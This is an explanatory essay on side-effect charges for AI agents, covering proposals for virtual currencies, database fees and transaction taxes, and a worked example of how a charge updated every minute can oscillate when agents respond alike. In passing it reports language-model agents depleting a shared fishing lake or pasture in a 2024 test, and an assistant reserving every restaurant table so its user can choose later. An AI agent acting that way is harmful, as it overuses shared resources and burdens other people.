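A limited search found no experiment in which language-model agents paid a usage charge that changed with their own demand. The nearest example is a simulation of toll roads in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025). Travellers with identical salaries choose between a free road that takes 45 minutes when empty and two faster toll roads. One toll road takes 30 minutes when empty and costs HK$30. If all the traffic chose it, the trip would take 41 minutes, so the toll would save 4 minutes over the empty free road instead of 15. But the toll is fixed, so the simulation can't show how travellers would respond to one that changes with congestion.

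Prices in trading experiments do react to the agents, but a trader faces a different decision from an agent that pays to use a service. A trader who buys at a high price can still profit if the price rises further. The agent paying for a service has to decide whether to finish its task now and pay the fee, or wait. The trading results therefore can't show how many agents would put off their work when a fee rises, or whether they would all start again when it falls.

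## Charging AI agents for their side effects

Sending a thousand requests to a public website costs an AI agent's owner almost nothing, but it may slow the site down for everybody else. Several research groups have proposed making agents or their owners pay for such effects. Whether synchronized responses would undermine these charges depends on the kind of harm, how often the charge changes and how similar the agents are.

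### What researchers have proposed

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, suggest giving every user the same amount of a virtual currency, which their agents would use to bid in auctions for computing power, data or a high-priority slot for a task. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, want equal budgets because people with better agents would otherwise tend to get better deals, though they admit that a more capable agent might still bid more skilfully. An auction could also prevent some overshoot, as with bids for electricity.

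Three months later, much of the same team proposed side-effect charges outright in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). Agents would pay for using a disproportionate amount of computing power, filling shared sources with useless information and adding to the risk of a system-wide failure. Their example is a database that many agents search. If 95% of what an agent adds is already in the database, the addition makes later searches slower and less accurate, so the agent pays a high fee. The fee is low for an agent that adds new, verifiable information.

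Copies of one agent could unintentionally undermine this fee, which depends on how closely an entry resembles those already in the database. If a thousand copies submit the same new summary in the same minute, each may pay the low fee for something new because the database doesn't yet contain a similar entry. The operator would have to check entries one at a time to prevent this.

The same paper suggests a tiny tax on every exchange between agents, modelled on the Tobin tax, a proposed levy on financial transactions meant to calm rapid trading. A tax of 0.2 cents would stop an agent from switching suppliers to save 0.1 cents, but every agent would still switch to save a whole cent.

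Other proposals would tax the resources that AI uses. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) considers taxes on data centers' electricity, on carbon emissions or on the number of calculations a company runs. It also supports the idea of a "token tax" on the text that AI companies sell. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax on data centers' electricity use. It notes that tax revenue can also compensate the people who bear the costs, or pay for government oversight of AI.

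Some harms are hard to price. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) focuses mainly on the risk that builds up when companies use agents' unchecked work. It acknowledges that private insurers may be unable to cover the largest of these risks. Faivre and Cen think discrimination and loss of privacy may be poorly suited to a tax.

Some evidence suggests that agents will overuse a shared resource if no charge or rule limits them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes a 2024 test in which groups of language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Those models are now old, and the test had no charge, so it can't show how agents would respond to one.

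### Could the charge itself cause swings?

Many researchers who write about groups of AI agents mention the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that automated traders contributed to the crash but didn't cause it. Hammond and colleagues explain that agents can destabilize a market if they respond to the same signal with similar strategies. They add that the problem could become much worse if a handful of models made the decisions for a vast number of agents.

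They suggest limiting such instability by restricting how many agents interact, perhaps with "methods akin to congestion pricing". Tomašev and colleagues propose their tax on exchanges partly as protection against flash crashes. Both treat a charge as a remedy for synchronized behavior, but on the power grid the price is often the common signal that machines synchronize to.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives an example in which many consumers have agents that shop for insurance or energy. Suppose three energy retailers have 30,000 customers each, and all 90,000 customers use such agents. One retailer cuts its price by a dollar a month, and the agents move everyone to it. It has bought only enough power for 30,000 customers, so it has to buy the rest at short notice and raise its price. The agents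 then move all 90,000 customers to the next cheapest retailer, and the cycle repeats.

Reid and colleagues recommend a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, plus automatic pauses when too many agents act alike. A delay gives people time to step in, but if it is the same for everyone, it can prolong the swings. A retailer, for example, may keep advertising its low price for a week because the new customers haven't arrived yet, and more agents sign up in the meantime. Showing the retailer its pending orders immediately would avoid this.

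They recommend pricing for a different problem, agents using up a shared resource. In one of their examples, a team of agents shares a daily allowance of paid requests to an outside service. Each agent uses the allowance freely, so it runs out well before the end of the day and every task stalls. They don't draw this conclusion in the example, but the tasks would probably all restart when the allowance is renewed, much as air conditioners do after an afternoon of high electricity prices.

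A pause has the same weakness. Tomašev and colleagues want automatic "circuit breakers" that raise the cost of transactions or halt agents when activity looks dangerous. If the halt ends for every agent at the same time, all the postponed work can return at once. The researchers also call for safe ways to resume after stopping an agent, and staggered restarts could be one of them.

### An invented scenario for the smart grid

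Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, describe herding among AI agents that trade electricity. They constructed the scenario from what such agents can already do, and it has four steps:

1. A favorable forecast for renewable energy appears in the news.
2. Trading programs that scan the news treat it as a reason to buy, and the price of electricity rises slightly.
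3. Other programs that follow price trends buy too, so the price rises further.
4. Industry news sites report the increase, which attracts more buyers.

The price eventually stops reflecting the cost of generation and may crash. The first step is odd, because more wind or sunshine normally makes electricity cheaper, so the programs would be wrong to buy. Darius and colleagues say they don't predict that mature trading agents would follow prices up indefinitely. They cite a study that found more herding in energy markets during crises such as Covid-19, but the study covers market participants in general, not AI agents.

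The scenario also works differently from a side-effect charge. The traders buy more as the price rises, which pushes the price up further. Agents that pay a usage charge do less as the charge rises, which pushes it back down, and the danger is that they cut back too much. A grid could have both problems, but evidence of one isn't evidence of the other.

### When timing changes the harm

Synchronization is a problem for only some side effects. If harm is proportional to activity, 200 units of activity one hour and none the next do as much harm as 100 units in each hour. If harm is instead the square of activity, the steady pattern does 100² = 10,000 units of harm an hour. The alternating pattern does 200² = 40,000 in one hour and none in the next, which averages 20,000 an hour, or twice as much.

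The average of a squared quantity is the square of its average plus its variance, so the variance formula for chargers also gives the extra harm from synchronization. Suppose 10,000 agents are each active a tenth of the time. If they act independently, they do 0.09% more harm than a steady load of 1,000 active agents. A correlation of 0.01 between agents raises the extra harm to 9%, and 0.1 raises it to 90%.

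At many facilities, harm starts only when load passes a threshold, instead of rising smoothly. A website that can handle 150 requests a second has no trouble with a steady 100, but if the load alternates between 0 and 200, it turns away 50 requests in every busy second. If it can handle 250, neither pattern does harm. A few harms shrink when activity bunches together. Ten messages that arrive at 3 a.m. wake a sleeping person once, whereas ten spread through the night may wake them ten times.

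| Side effect | What the harm depends on | Does synchronization matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon emissions | Total over many years | Hardly |
| Repetitive entries in a shared database | Total stored | Only if it lets agents avoid the fee |
| Requests to a website | Load at each moment compared with capacity | Yes |
| Data centers' electricity use | For power lines, the highest load | Yes |
| Data centers' water use | For rivers, the total; for pipes, the highest flow | For the pipes |
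| Tables that assistants book and later cancel | Number held at the same time | Yes |

Hammond and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. One assistant doing this is a nuisance, but a thousand doing it on the same Saturday could leave restaurants fully booked with half their tables empty.

Whether a charge should vary also depends on the type of harm. If each ton of carbon does the same damage, the right charge per ton is the same at noon and at midnight, so agents have no price changes to respond to. If harm is the square of the load, one more unit of load adds about 20 units of harm when the load is 10 and about 200 when it is 100, so the charge has to rise and fall with the load. The side effects that need a varying charge are therefore mostly those that synchronization makes worse.

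Even a carbon charge can become a changing signal if it varies with the mix of power stations in use. Suppose agents pay less per kilowatt-hour whenever the wind is strong. If enough of them wait for those hours, their combined demand can exceed the wind power available, and a gas-fired station has to start.

### A charge updated every minute

Suppose a public archive lets AI agents search its records for a small charge. 10,000 agents use it to work through long lists of searches that can wait, and each sends a search in about half of all minutes, so the archive sets a target of 5,000 searches a minute. Every minute, it recalculates the charge in proportion to the measured load, so a load 10% above target makes the charge 10% higher than normal. A proportional charge suits a harm that grows with the square of the load, because the harm added by each extra search is then roughly proportional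 to the load.

The responder is the part of each agent that decides how often to search. Some agents use a cautious model, which makes a further cut in searches every minute that the charge is above normal. Each cut is 0.2% of the usual search rate for every 1% that the charge is above normal. Other agents use an eager model, which cuts by 1.2% instead. Both models increase searches by the same rule when the charge is below normal. These figures are invented, because nobody seems to have measured how strongly AI agents respond to a usage charge.

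The strength of the combined response is k, the fraction of the visible excess that the agents remove each minute. It is 0.2 if every agent is cautious and 1.2 if every agent is eager. If a share f of them is eager, then

k = 0.2 + f

The archive takes time to count searches and publish the charge, so agents respond to a load that is two minutes old. With this two-period delay, swings die out only if k is below 0.62. The charge therefore works as long as fewer than about 42% of the agents use the eager model.

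The table shows what happens after the load suddenly rises 10% above target. The last column is the typical random variation in load from minute to minute, before the agents respond to it.

| Share of eager agents | k | First dip below target | Next peak above target | Random variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2 | 0.4% | Under 0.1% | 1% |
| 10% | 0.3 | 2.6% | 0.6% | 4% |
| 40% | 0.6 | 10.4% | 10.0% | 16% |
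| 60% | 0.8 | 15.6% | 21.5% | 24% |

When 40% of agents are eager, the load is still swinging by nearly 10% 15 minutes later. When 60% are eager, the second dip is 32%, and the swings grow until agents either stop completely or search as fast as they can.

The random variation comes from correlation between agents. For this column, any two copies of the eager model are assumed to have a correlation of 0.16, the value Chong and colleagues measured when all 11 players in the minority game used Gemini 3.1 Pro. All other pairs are assumed to be independent. Two agents picked at random both use the eager model with probability f², so the average correlation is 0.16 × f². The 10,000 agents vary as much as about 590 independent agents would when 10% are eager, and as much as about 17 would when 60% are. The real correlation for a task like this could be quite different. Ross and colleagues found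 correlated trades between different models, but call it an open question whether the same happens outside finance.

Correlation and strength of response are separate problems. An agent that decides partly by chance still searches less often, on average, when the charge goes up. Across thousands of agents the randomness nearly cancels out, leaving the average response. So even independent agents can produce growing swings if k is too large. Correlation adds random bumps in the load, which also move the charge, so the agents respond to them as if they were a lasting excess.

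Both problems get worse as the eager model becomes more popular. The change could also happen overnight, if a developer's update makes half of the cautious agents eager. A stable charge can then become unstable even though the archive has changed nothing. Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators might control the timing of model updates for the most important systems. A gradual rollout would give the archive time to notice growing swings before they became severe.

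The archive could also make the charge less steep. If it halved the slope, 60% eager agents would give a k of 0.4, and the swings would die out. But a load 10% above target would then raise the charge by only 5%, which is less than the extra harm. A charge steep enough to reflect the harm may be too steep to keep the load stable, given how the agents respond.

Reducing the delay avoids this compromise. If agents responded to the current minute's load, k could be as high as 2, so the charge would settle even if every agent were eager. The archive counts its own searches, so it should be able to shorten the delay more easily than a grid operator could. But the example leaves out postponed searches, and a backlog of them could still return all at once when the charge fell.

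### Where the comparison with electricity holds

The comparison is strongest when many agents buy the same service and can wait for a lower charge. An agent can write or install a short program that checks the charge every minute and starts work when it is below a set limit, so the agent doesn't have to reason about each price. The program responds to a given charge the same way every time, even if the output of the model that chose it varies. A default limit in a popular tool could therefore synchronize agents, as the default start time synchronizes chargers.

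Agents may also get their tools from similar authors. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that the share of publicly available agent tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. If the same few coding models write the rules for waiting, those rules may be similar even when the agents that use them aren't. This is a plausible route to synchronization, but the figure doesn't measure how similar the tools are.

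Speed is another similarity. A person who saw that searches had become more expensive might finish the list anyway, while an agent can stop within a second and resume just as fast. Reid and colleagues consider the speed and scale of such feedback the main novelty of AI agents, except in markets that already have high-speed trading.

### Where it may fail

Agents do more varied work than car chargers. One may be answering a waiting customer while another sorts files for next month. If only 30% of the archive's agents could wait and the rest ignored the charge, a k of 0.8 would fall to 0.24, and the swings would die out. Electricity users vary too, and the charger's job is simple mainly because engineers automated the easy part first. The share of agents that can wait could grow as owners give them more background work.

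Unlike a charger, an agent might also realize that others will respond to the same charge. Hammond and colleagues suggest that systems derived from the same base model may find it easier to reason about one another. But copies of one model would need some way to decide which of them should wait. The archive could use account numbers for this, for example by asking odd-numbered accounts to search in odd minutes. Agents that predict one another well might also learn to hold back together just long enough to bring the charge down.

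Companies that run AI models could schedule the work centrally. A company that receives requests from a million copies of its model can spread them over the night without needing the copies to agree. It has good reason to do this when the overload would affect its own computers, but much less when the agents are overloading somebody else's website. Central scheduling still produced a peak in the Scottish and Southern trial, because the company doing the scheduling had no information about the local network.

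Online services can also refuse work or put it in a queue, as Ethereum does with transactions that don't fit in a block. The archive can cap searches at 6,000 a minute whatever the charge is. The swings would then leave capacity unused in quiet minutes and make agents wait in busy ones, but they wouldn't damage anything. A website without such a limit is more like the neighborhood transformer, because too much demand at once can overload it.

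Many of the charges now in force or under discussion barely vary over time. A flat tax on each kilowatt-hour that a data center uses gives it a reason to use less power, but no reason to move its work to another hour. Ohio's regulator requires large data centers to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they have contracted for, for up to 12 years. A site that contracts for 100 megawatts and uses 60 still pays for 85. According to Faivre and Cen, the aim is to keep other customers from paying for power lines that data centers ordered but didn't use. A payment like this can't make data centers' power use swing from hour to hour, but it also does little to discourage them from using power when the grid is busiest.

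Cheaper AI services at night would be an intermediate case. If a company halved its price at midnight, agents whose work can wait might all start then, as cars do on a night tariff. A fixed discount couldn't cause oscillation, and the company could limit the peak with a queue. If it recalculated the discount every few minutes from the load on its computers, the limits from the archive example would apply.

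Data centers that follow electricity prices would recreate the problem on the grid. One that postpones 100 megawatts of work until power gets cheaper shifts as much load as about 14,000 cars charging at 7 kilowatts. Its owner would notice the effect on the price, and so would have a reason for restraint that a car owner lacks. A grid operator could also agree on a schedule with a dozen data centers far more easily than with 14,000 drivers.
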